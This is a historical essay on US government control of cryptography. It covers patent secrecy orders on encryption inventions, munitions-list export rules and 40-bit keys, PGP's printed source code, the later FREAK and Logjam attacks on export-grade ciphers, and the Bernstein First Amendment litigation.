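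The NSA may not have been entitled to request the order. A National Science Foundation grant had supported Davida's work, and according to his patent, the government has rights in the invention. The House committee read the Act to mean that if an agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may ask for secrecy. On this reading, the decision might have belonged to the foundation. But Congress had never settled whether a limited right, such as a licence to use the invention, counted as a property interest.

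The university's chancellor in Milwaukee wrote to the director of the National Science Foundation for help. Before the director could reply, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and then the *New York Times* reported the story. On 15 June, eight weeks after the order arrived, Davida received a one-paragraph notice cancelling it. Bremer explained that his foundation had not used the formal procedure for getting an order cancelled, in which the most common argument is that the material is already too widely published to be secret. He credited the cancellation to the Milwaukee administration's own appeals. Inman later described the order as a well-meaning attempt to hold a line "that had clearly already been passed by", and blamed a system that let a mid-level employee make the decision.

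### Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler

Inman had made the decision on the other secrecy order himself, so he could not blame a mid-level employee for it. The order covered a scrambler that Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller had invented for telephone and radio conversations. They hoped it would cost far less than those already on sale. It used spread spectrum, which spreads a signal over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs, in a pattern that the receiver must know.

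A declassified NSA account, which the same reader quoted on Schneier on Security, describes how the agency split over the application. Neither the research and engineering staff nor the communications security staff, who protected American messages, thought the device needed secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, who ran communications security, argued that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many unclassified spread-spectrum systems were in circulation. Operations, which intercepted foreign messages, thought the invention could be dangerous and wanted a secrecy order. Inman sided with Operations, choosing to "err on the side of national security."

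He told the House committee that the Act forced him into "a quick, snap decision." The dates support his account. Nicolai and his partners filed their application on 20 October 1977, so the six months ended on 20 April 1978, about when the NSA obtained its order. An agency that is still unsure on the last day has reason to ask for secrecy, because it can lift an order later but cannot undo a publication.

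The secrecy order was still a damaging mistake. Nicolai accused the NSA of "a general plan" to limit Americans' privacy and suggested that it objected to his device because it would make telephones harder to bug. Inman complained that he heard from the inventors' lawyer and their publicity representative on the same day, and that the agency had advertised the scrambler by making people think it must be good if the NSA wanted to suppress it. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, after almost six months and nine days before the inventors' one-year deadline for filing abroad with the benefit of their original US filing date. They received their US patent in February 1980.

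Inman told the committee that the two cases revealed "not a faulty law but inadequate Government attention to its application." The committee thought the law was faulty too, and asked Congress to consider a more demonstrable standard of harm, a requirement that agency heads request orders personally, and a right for the Commissioner of Patents to refuse. The Act still has the old standard, and the Commissioner still has to comply with requests for orders.

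### An order on a scheme that was already public

The NSA had acted before Davida and Nicolai received their patents, but in 1987 the Army tried to suppress a scheme whose inventors had already been explaining it to audiences on three continents. The inventors, Amos Fiat, Uriel Feige and RSA co-inventor Adi Shamir, worked at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had found a practical way for someone to prove their identity by showing that they know a secret number, without revealing anything useful about it. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

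In its simplest form the scheme starts with a very large number, n, made by multiplying two primes. Anyone can square a number and take the remainder after dividing by n, but working back from that remainder to a square root is as hard as finding the two primes. The cardholder keeps a secret number, s, and publishes v, the remainder of s squared. All later calculations also keep only the remainder. To prove her identity:

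1. The cardholder picks a random number, r, and sends its square, x.
2. The checker asks for either r or r times s, choosing at random.
3. The cardholder sends the number requested, and the checker squares it. The result should be x in one case and x times v in the other.

An impostor can prepare an answer to either request but not both, so has an even chance of passing one round and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty. The real cardholder passes every time, and the checker sees only random-looking numbers.

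Bruce Schneier describes the order in his textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The three men applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986 and spent the rest of the year presenting the scheme at conferences in Israel, Europe and the United States. On 6 January 1987, three days before the six months ran out, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The inventors had to report every foreigner they had told about the scheme and warn every American they had told that disclosure carried penalties, even though all three were foreigners who had done the work in Israel. The Patent Office withdrew the order within days of the news spreading. Shamir and others believed that the NSA had got it lifted, though the agency made no official comment.

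Patent law makes such late orders quite likely. An American applicant can generally publish an invention and still apply for a patent within a year. Nestor notes that the America Invents Act, in force since 2013, widened the exceptions for earlier disclosures, especially those made abroad. If a researcher publishes a paper before filing, a secrecy order can bind the researcher but not the paper's readers. Nestor proposes narrowing these exceptions for inventions under secrecy orders and giving inventors more warning about which subjects are sensitive. That would make some inventors hesitate to publish, but not those who don't want a patent.

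### How many orders there are now

FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives Patent Office figures through 2024. For 2025, the total number of orders in force and the number on private inventors come from *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a patent attorney's video. The 2025 counts of new and cancelled orders come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article evidently updated since its original date, and they match the change in the total exactly.

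| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | In force at year end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The number of orders in effect keeps rising because agencies impose about seven for each one they lift. Private inventors receive few of them, and Hansen had never come across one in more than 25 years of practice. The NSA requested two of the 674 new orders between 2020 and 2024, while the Navy requested 367.

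The orders also differ in severity. Of the 356 in 2024, 103 concerned classified material. Another 145 were of the export-control type, the mildest, which can let an inventor disclose the invention domestically for legitimate business purposes. The number of secrecy orders therefore overstates how many inventions are kept entirely secret.

### What secrecy does to later inventions

The Second World War provides the best test of how these orders affect later research, because the government imposed thousands of them in a few years and then lifted most of them together. The number in force grew from 727 in December 1941 to 8,293 three years later. In a 2019 working paper, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, the economist Daniel Gross studied some 11,000 wartime applications. He found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also held back commercial use and made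 other inventors less likely to build on the work. Companies whose inventions were put under orders shifted their patenting towards other fields, and this lasted well after the war.

*Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and co-authors, compared inventions that had been under peacetime secrecy orders with closely related ones that had not. Far fewer later patents cited the secret inventions or closely resembled them in wording. The gap persisted after the orders ended, as the online encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* also notes.

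Some of this gap may have causes other than secrecy. Agencies select inventions with military uses, which might have led to fewer civilian inventions anyway, and matching by subject can only partly correct for that. Engineers with security clearances may also have built on a secret invention in work that is still secret, which counts of public patents would miss. Neither explanation fits a general-purpose encryption device very well, since it had obvious civilian uses.

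## Encryption on the munitions list, and what the listing did

Secrecy orders covered only people who applied for patents, and a company could sell encryption for years without doing so. Export control covered anyone who sent encryption abroad. It also affected encryption inside the United States, where no law limited what people could sell or use. American computer and software companies made about half their sales to foreign customers, so many of them built one version weak enough to export and sold it to everyone.

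### How software became a munition

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president draw up a list of munitions and forbids anyone to export an item on it without a licence. The State Department administered this US Munitions List under the ITAR. The list included tanks, missiles and warships, and its Category XIII(b) covered cryptographic equipment, components and "software with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Items on the list were supposed to be "inherently military in character", but the buyer's intended use made no difference, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's review of encryption policy. A program for encrypting spreadsheet files was therefore a munition even if all its buyers were civilians.

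The official reason for the controls was the NSA's long-standing concern. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling on them, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), quoted a senior State Department official who said that the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets "deny the United States Government access to information vital to national security interests." The Council's committee identified a second purpose. Any company that wanted to export had to show its product to the government first, which gave officials a detailed view of what the industry was building and some influence over it.

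Senior intelligence officials told the committee that they expected to lose much of their ability to read foreign messages eventually, whatever the rules were. They wanted to delay that loss, so it is fairer to judge the controls by how long they delayed it than by whether strong encryption spread in the end.

The exemptions followed the same reasoning. A product that only checks a user's identity, or detects whether someone has altered a file, doesn't hide anything from an eavesdropper. By 1990 the State Department had transferred all such products to the Commerce Department, which had milder rules. Products made solely for banking could use keys of any length, because officials thought the world's financial system should be well protected. From 1992, mass-market software could also move to Commerce if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

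The listing hurt even exempt products, though. Kerberos, a free system for checking the identity of computer users, could also encrypt their connections. To stay clear of the export rules, most sites that distributed it removed all of its encryption code, including the part that the identity checks relied on. As far as the committee knew, nobody had obtained a formal ruling on a version that only checked identities.

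### One product's route abroad

In 1995, a company wanting to sell a German customer a spreadsheet program that encrypted files with DES, the 56-bit government standard, would already have had to register with the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls. Makers of encryption had to register even if they never exported anything.

A company's next step was to talk to the NSA, which advised the State Department on these cases. The agency encouraged companies to come while they were still designing a product, though it would not promise a licence for one that did not yet exist. It was willing to sign agreements to protect their trade secrets.

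A company could ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction, on whether its encryption program belonged on the Munitions List or the Commerce Department's list. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could buy something equivalent elsewhere, and it usually reviewed a product only once. The State Department had no deadline and could refuse on the general ground that an export was against the national interest.

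The State Department moved a program from the Munitions List to the Commerce list almost automatically if it used a 40-bit key with one of two approved ciphers, RC2 or RC4. The department sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its program and returned the result, and the program moved if this matched the known answer. Usually only the object code moved. The source code, which a buyer could easily modify, stayed on the Munitions List. A DES program did not qualify, so a company that wanted to export one needed a munitions licence. It had to name the customer and the intended use, and include a clause in the sales contract that bound the customer to any restrictions on use and resale. If the department refused, its reasons could be classified, and the company could not appeal to an independent body.

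Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, and within a few weeks. Companies replied that the real negotiation took place before they applied, and that they did not apply if the NSA had told them informally that the answer would be no. Both accounts can be true, so the approval rate is nearly useless as evidence of how strict the controls were.

Some delays had little to do with code-breaking. When an American bank wanted to send encryption to its own branch in China, the State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm. The committee noted that the department sometimes refused licences that the NSA had been willing to grant, and that the NSA then got the blame.

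### What counted as an export

Mailing a disk abroad was plainly an export. The committee could find no formal document that settled whether putting a program on an American internet site also counted as one. The closest was a March 1994 letter from the State Department to one lawyer, which was not binding on anyone, including the department. It suggested that a site could offer encryption software if only computers in the United States and Canada could reach it. Alternatively, the site could keep the software in a folder whose name changed every few minutes, and show the current name next to a notice that the software was for American and Canadian use only.

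Carrying encryption software abroad on a laptop also counted as an export, so for years Americans who travelled with it for their own use needed a temporary export licence. The government promised in February 1994 to drop this requirement but took two years to do it. Under the final rule, travellers had to keep the software with them or locked in a hotel room or safe, and keep records of each trip for five years.

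The rules on technical data covered ideas as well as products. In a February 1980 newsletter, the State Department told researchers that they needed its approval before disclosing such data to foreigners at conferences or in informal discussions. Basic theoretical research was exempt, but algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application" were not. The department also said that publishing within the United States required no approval. A professor could therefore publish a method in a journal that foreigners could read, but might need permission to explain it to a foreign student. Officials hardly ever enforced this part of the rules.

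An algorithm described in words or equations was technical data, while the same algorithm written as source code was a product. The legal difference was fairly small at the time, but much of the later argument in court depended on it.

### Export-grade keys

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, took on a public challenge to decrypt a message protected by a 40-bit key in the exportable version of Netscape's web browser. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, and found the key in eight days after trying a little more than half of the possible keys. In January 1996, an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

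The student's computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long that computer and one testing a trillion keys a second would each take to try every key of various lengths. On average, a search succeeds in half the time shown.

| Key length | Possible keys | At 830,000 keys a second | At a trillion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 1 second |
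| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 700,000 years | 7 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

A 128-bit key is 88 bits longer than a 40-bit one, and each extra bit doubles the work, so the search takes about 300 trillion trillion times as long. The faster machine would need several hundred million times the age of the universe.

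The committee found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. The detailed conditions appeared only in a State Department newsletter, so officials could change them without asking for public comment. One condition set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that a program used to exchange its secret keys. This limit attracted less attention than the 40-bit one but caused trouble for far longer. Public keys have to be much longer than secret ones because an attacker can break them with mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key.

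Americans could legally buy 128-bit products throughout this period, but many used weaker ones. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser in the United States with 128-bit encryption, and gave away a 40-bit version online that foreigners could also download. The free version was more convenient, so it was much more common even among Americans. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that domestic customers could replace, though the committee expected that many would not. Writing two versions of a program cost little, but marketing and supporting both cost much more.

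### PGP, on disk and on paper

Unlike large companies, Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, had no sales to lose if he ignored the rules. In 1991 he wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with public-key methods and had no 40-bit limit. In *Author's preface to the book*, written for a book containing PGP's source code, Zimmermann (1995) recalled writing the program without funding and in a hurry. The Senate was considering a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages, and he wanted people to have PGP before any such law passed.

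In June 1991 somebody posted PGP to Usenet, a network of discussion groups with readers around the world. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put it on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Federal prosecutors in California investigated him for about three years, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining the decision.

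In *News Release*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), guessed at why the government dropped the case. Zimmermann might not have broken the law. The government might also have feared that a court would rule that posting software on an American site was not an export, or would strike down the export law. The prosecutor, William Keane, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," a remark that McCullagh (1996) passed on to a mailing list in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*. Because the government didn't explain why it dropped the case, people who posted encryption software online still faced the threat of prosecution.

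The investigation does not seem to have slowed PGP down. By 1996 it was one of the most widely used systems for secure email on the internet, and Zimmermann thought the publicity had helped. But the investigation did intimidate people. Hal Finney had worked on PGP's second version, but Zimmermann left him out of the preface because Finney lived within reach of American prosecutors.

Meanwhile, Zimmermann's supporters had noticed that the government treated printed code differently from code on a disk. An engineer named Philip Karn had asked the State Department for a ruling on Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed working source code and came with a disk of the same code. The department let him export the book but not the disk. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and Zimmermann applied for a ruling on it. He pointed out that a reader could scan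 the pages and turn them back into a program, and that it would be awkward for the government to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library.

The book had no ruling when it went on sale, but foreign distributors sold it anyway. In September 1995, Hortmann wrote from the University of Bremen, in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, about rebuilding the program by scanning a copy. Two years later, volunteers did this for a new version whose code filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. They carried the books to Norway to scan them, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. The export was legal because the rules still allowed people to publish source code as books and send them abroad, as the pseudonymous Antonomasia (1997) explained to a mailing list in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*.

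Many cryptographers laughed at the distinction between printed code and code on a disk, but the National Research Council took the government's side more seriously. Having to type or scan the code was one more obstacle for an adversary, who might make mistakes along the way. Releasing the disk would also have made it hard for officials to refuse anyone else's source code. A couple of copies of PGP abroad were harmless, but 20 million might not be, and the regulations let officials respond to the number of users only by treating the program itself as a weapon. The committee still concluded that the system looked "manifestly ridiculous" when officials pushed it to an extreme.

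### The retreat from 1996

The committee recommended that the government relax the controls gradually but not abolish them. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES easily, and thought DES would be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade. That was optimistic, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation built its DES-breaking machine two years later.

In December 1996 the government moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list and left military encryption where it was. Much of the old control remained, because Commerce wrote special rules for encryption. Other software escaped control if it was already public, came from basic research or was available from foreign suppliers, but the Ninth Circuit noted that none of these exceptions applied to encryption. Under the new rules, posting encryption software on a site that foreigners could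 reach counted as an export unless the person took adequate precautions to keep them out, which settled an old question about the internet. Printed source code remained uncontrolled, though the department reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

The government also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that gave officials a way to recover the keys. It dropped that condition at the end of 1998.

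The largest change came in January 2000, while several constitutional challenges to the rules were in the courts. Anyone could now publish encryption source code on the internet without a licence or a review, provided the code was publicly available and free of any fee for commercial use, and the author sent the government a copy or the web address. Companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most customers abroad after a technical review. The rule, which EFF (2000) put online, still let the government review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments.

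Later rules mostly reduced the paperwork. From June 2002, companies could export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence after a 30-day review, according to the Federal Register (2002). The Federal Register's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) ended the review for less sensitive products and had companies register instead. Years later, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, adjusted the details to match a list that the United States and its partners had agreed on. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the encryption is non-standard.

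Encryption exports are still controlled in 2026. An exporter of stronger encryption formally needs a licence for every country except Canada, but exceptions now cover most commercial products. Companies must still submit some products for review and report on others, and they cannot use the exceptions to supply embargoed countries. Hardly any of the controls still apply to someone who publishes a standard cipher for free.

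### Whether the controls delayed strong encryption

In 1996, defenders of the controls pointed out that few people abroad used encryption and that a large share of the messages the United States intercepted were in plain text. Only the intelligence agencies could count those messages, and they did not publish the figures. But 13 of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that the classified details did not change the broad argument.

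The committee agreed that the controls had caused some delay. The controls had clearly limited foreign sales of American products with strong encryption. American companies accounted for more than half of the world's sales of information technology, and very few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. A January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found none. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weakening the main American products weakened most of the encryption that ordinary users had.

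The delay probably mattered more for the volume of encrypted traffic than for any one message. An agency that searches millions of messages for a few interesting ones needs to read each one with little computing. Even 40-bit encryption would make that far harder if everyone used it, because the agency can't use days of computing on each message just to find out whether it is worth reading. Keeping encryption inconvenient and rare was therefore useful to the NSA even if it could break the exportable kind.

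Critics replied that strong encryption was available abroad anyway. Trusted Information Systems, a company, counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and earlier figures suggest that several hundred of them were foreign. The widely quoted count covered products on offer and did not measure their quality or use. The company had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it had brochures for. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and found serious flaws in the products. One British product accepted keys a single character long, and a Danish one restricted its keys so much that many users would end up with fewer than 40 bits. American products were not obviously better. A magazine reviewer with no training in code-breaking opened protected files from four out of eight popular programs in under two hours.

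The committee also noted that encryption was rare even in the United States, where anyone could buy it, which weakened the case for the controls. Perhaps most people didn't care about encryption yet, and foreigners would have ignored it even without the controls. The committee guessed that both the controls and this lack of interest limited its use abroad, but could not separate their effects. The controls also could not affect the governments whose messages the NSA most wanted to read, because major powers designed their own ciphers.

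There is good evidence that the export rules caused some delay in the spread of strong encryption, mainly because the way it happened is so well documented. Netscape and Microsoft weakened products that millions of people used because of the rules. No one outside the agencies knows how much intelligence the country gained from this. The controls worked best on large companies with products to sell and reputations to protect. They worked poorly on free software, and hardly at all on knowledge, which the committee said they "cannot contain". *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) similarly argues that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

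### Lost sales

Software companies were sure that the controls were costing them a lot of money, but their estimates varied widely. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that put known losses in 1993 at $160 million. The Business Software Alliance said that year that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project, another industry group, estimated that by 2000 companies might lose $3 billion to $6 billion a year on encryption products, and ten times as much on the computer systems that went with them.

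These figures came from groups that were lobbying against the controls, and most are forecasts of sales at risk rather than counts of sales lost. National security officials thought the figures were much too high. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, and was confident only about the lower end, a few hundred million dollars a year.

Part of the problem was deciding what counted as a lost sale. Customers rarely say why they chose a competitor, and some may never have approached an American company because they expected trouble with the licence. Encryption was also usually a small part of a larger product. Businesses bought Lotus Notes to let their staff work together on documents, but they would not have bought it without encryption. If a foreign customer turned it down because the exportable version's encryption was too weak, it is unclear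 whether to count the whole price as lost or only a small part of it.

Some individual cases were convincing. The Software Publishers Association told the committee about one company that had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES products to a foreign firm. Some companies would speak to the committee only in confidence, fearing that public criticism would hurt their next licence application. These accounts make it hard to doubt that the controls hurt business, though nobody measured by how much. The larger fear, that foreign companies would take over the industry, did not come true, but the government relaxed the controls before anyone could find out whether it would have.

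### Weak keys that outlived the rules

The controls also left American companies less secure abroad. One multinational had customer support offices in China, where intruders copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules made this difficult because a Chinese company owned the site. The committee warned that thieves would attack wherever the encryption was weakest, so weak encryption overseas also endangered secrets from the United States.

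Researchers found the clearest evidence of lasting harm in 2015. Secure websites use a protocol called TLS, in which a browser and a server first agree on a cipher. In the 1990s, its predecessor included deliberately weak "export-grade" ciphers so that browsers that could legally be exported could connect to secure sites. Nobody needed these ciphers after 2000, but many servers kept supporting them.

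In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) explains in detail. It works as follows:

1. A browser asks a server for a connection with normal RSA encryption.
2. An attacker on the network intercepts the request and replaces it with one for export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit public key, signed with its genuine certificate.
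4. Because of a programming mistake, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, works out the private key, and can then read or change what passes over the connection.

Scans at the time showed that more than a third of secure websites with valid certificates still accepted export-grade RSA. Less than two weeks after the disclosure, a live online election began in the Australian state of New South Wales, and the iVote study found the weakness on an outside server that supplied code to the election website.

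A second attack, Logjam, appeared two months later and used export-grade versions of the Diffie-Hellman method. This method relies on a large prime number, which the export-grade versions limited to 512 bits. Many servers used the same few primes, so an attacker could do the slowest part of the calculation once for a popular prime and then quickly break connections to the servers that used it. *The problem of popular primes* (2016) gives the original researchers' estimate that 8.4% of the top million websites were vulnerable.

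These figures are much firmer than the estimates of lost sales, because researchers could connect to the servers and see what they accepted. But the figures measure exposure, and nobody knows how many people lost anything to either attack. The export rules were not the only cause. FREAK also needed a programming mistake, and server operators had had fifteen years to switch the old options off. Some operators chose weak keys that no export rule required. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), a survey of email servers, found 768-bit Diffie-Hellman keys in the ordinary, non-export settings of 6 to 7% of the servers people use to collect their mail.

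Still, the 512-bit options existed only because of the export rules, and they put people at risk, including the Americans the rules were supposed to protect. The options have been slow to disappear. Among the websites with the worst security grade in *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021), about a quarter still supported export-grade or similarly obsolete ciphers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) still checked servers for both kinds of export-grade key, 26 years after the government stopped requiring them.

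## The Bernstein case and its relatives

The best-known lawsuits against the encryption export rules came from a graduate student, an engineer and a law professor, rather than from the companies that were losing sales. All three argued that the First Amendment protected what they wanted to publish, a position the government's lawyers had partly agreed with since 1978.

### The Justice Department's warning

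Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, whether the arms-export rules could lawfully cover codes that scientists developed without government money or supervision. The office answered on 11 May 1978 that they could not. Its lawyers thought the rules imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas without meaningful safeguards, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary of the opinion, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*.

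Officials might have replied that they were regulating the conduct of exporting and restricted speech only as a side effect. Courts judge such rules fairly leniently under *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. A rule passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than necessary. The office's lawyers thought this test was too lenient here because the parts of the rules on technical data "are directed at communication". Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the passage eighteen years later in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*.

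In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed a conviction for exporting a tape-wrapping technique with uses in missile parts. The court upheld the State Department's technical data rules by reading them narrowly, to cover only information significantly and directly related to a particular munition. If the information also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the exporter knew or had reason to know of the prohibited use. The Office of Legal Counsel advised that August that the decision supported controls on blueprints and similar material but did not settle whether the government could restrict ideas about codes.

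The office kept repeating its warning. In 1981 it accepted that the State Department could require licences from people who helped foreign companies develop sensitive technology, but not from a university lecturer, or an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home, merely because a listener might take the information abroad and use it. In a second opinion that month, on the Commerce Department's rules, the office wrote that the government could reach far more disclosures by punishing them afterwards than by requiring permission beforehand, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

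The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) reviewed a draft that let universities share technical data with most of their full-time foreign employees. Professors would still have needed written consent to share it with a foreign student, a part-time colleague or a visitor at a conference. The office urged the State Department to narrow the rules itself rather than leave that to the courts. The department kept the licence requirement but said it would read the rules as narrowly as the Ninth Circuit had.

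### Snuffle and the State Department's answers

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he noticed that the Munitions List covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. People use them to check whether a file has changed. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd, because it is easy to build a cipher out of a hash function.

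He wrote Snuffle to prove it. In outline, a program of this kind runs a hash function on a secret key and some of the text it has already processed, then uses the output to scramble the next characters. Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until the user supplied one.

In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether its rules covered his academic paper on Snuffle and two files of source code, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. The department replied in August that Snuffle was a munition, but that a commercial product containing it might not be. Bernstein could not tell whether the answer included his paper, and after months of bad-tempered letters he asked again, listing five items separately. Patel set out the replies in her second opinion, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*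 (1996).

| Item | October 1993 | June 1995, after he sued | July 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | Munition | Does "not appear" to be technical data | Not controlled |
| Two source code files | Munition | Munition | No change |
| Two sets of instructions in English | Munition | Technical data | Free to publish or teach, but he needed a licence if he meant to help a foreigner operate encryption software |

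For nearly two years, the government had officially treated a mathematics paper as a weapon. It blamed Bernstein for presenting his application confusingly. Patel found the episode "disquieting". When the government argued that any person of ordinary intelligence could understand the rules, she replied that this was "a bit of dissimulation, unless it is a confession", since the officials who administered the rules had misclassified the paper.

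### Judge Patel's rulings

Bernstein sued in February 1995, and the government asked Patel to dismiss the case. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the Munitions List. In April 1996 Patel accepted that she could not review the listing of a particular item, but held that she could decide whether the law behind the listing was constitutional.

The government also argued that source code was conduct because its purpose was to make a computer do something. Patel answered that courts ask whether conduct is expressive, as with burning a flag, only when nobody has used words. Snuffle was written in a language, and she saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and French or German. She also held that being useful didn't make code any less speech. Recipes and repair manuals are useful but are still speech, and the law protects music even when it is recorded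 as holes in a player piano's paper roll, which direct the instrument rather than a musician. She suggested that even object code works as a language, though she didn't need to decide that. At this stage Bernstein only had to show that his claims weren't frivolous.

In December 1996 she ruled on the licences. She relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Such a board is dangerous because it lets an official who may have strong reasons to refuse decide what people can publish, and the official can prevent publication simply by delaying the decision. The Supreme Court therefore required three safeguards, which the table compares with the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department rules that replaced them.

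| *Freedman* safeguard | State Department rules, as Patel found in 1996 | Commerce Department rules, as the appeals panel found in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| A short, fixed deadline for the decision | None | 90 days, but no limit once an application reached the President and no firm limit on appeals |
| Prompt review by a court | None | None |
| The government must go to court and justify a refusal | No such duty | The panel did not decide whether this safeguard applied |

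Patel held that the listing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. She called the State Department's licensing scheme "a paradigm of standardless discretion". Officials could revoke a licence without notice whenever they thought it advisable.

Patel did not accept national security as a justification for the licensing rules. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart thought that the government could stop a publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Patel concluded that the government's interest in continuing to read foreign messages did not meet that standard.

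She was more cautious about the technical data rules. She was inclined to agree with the Justice Department's old memoranda, but the Ninth Circuit's 1978 decision bound her, so she blocked those rules only where they concerned encryption. She also struck down two exemptions meant to protect academics, because nobody could tell what they covered. One exempted the kind of research that scientists ordinarily publish, but new ciphers fit that description and were also on the Munitions List. Striking down an exemption that researchers relied on was a little perverse, but she reasoned that careful people keep quiet when they can't tell what they are allowed to say.

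Bernstein also argued, more boldly, that encryption deserved special protection because it lets people speak privately. Patel declined to consider this argument. She wrote that Snuffle was speech "not because it enables encryption, but because it is itself speech." By this reasoning, a program's protective purpose doesn't affect whether it is speech, and a program for breaking ciphers would be speech for the same reason as one for making them.

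Her ruling was out of date almost at once, because President Clinton had already ordered the transfer of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which published its rules on 30 December. In his order, Clinton insisted that the government had to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveyed. Bernstein amended his complaint, and Patel (1997), in a third *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, also ruled against the new rules, which treated encryption software more harshly than other software and applied to a whole field of research. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* quotes her finding that the rules restrained "the most common expressive activities of scholars", such as teaching a class or writing to colleagues online, when these involved encryption programs. She ordered the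 department not to enforce the rules against Bernstein's publishing, but the injunction was on hold while the government appealed.

### The appeals panel's argument

In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion made a narrower argument than the one people often cite it for, that code is speech.

Fletcher began with how cryptographers use source code. Harold Abelson, an MIT professor, had supplied the court with an ancient method for finding square roots. To find the square root of 10, one guesses 3, divides 10 by the guess to get 3.333, and averages the two to get 3.167. Repeating the step gives 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Unlike the definition of a square root, the method shows how to find one. A few lines of source code state the method exactly, so other researchers can check it, compile it and try to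 break it. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, and the government had offered no evidence to the contrary.

The government replied that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine without conveying any information to the user. Fletcher answered that source code cannot run until someone translates it into object code, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. She also thought the argument was too broad, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that would not give the government the power to license speech.

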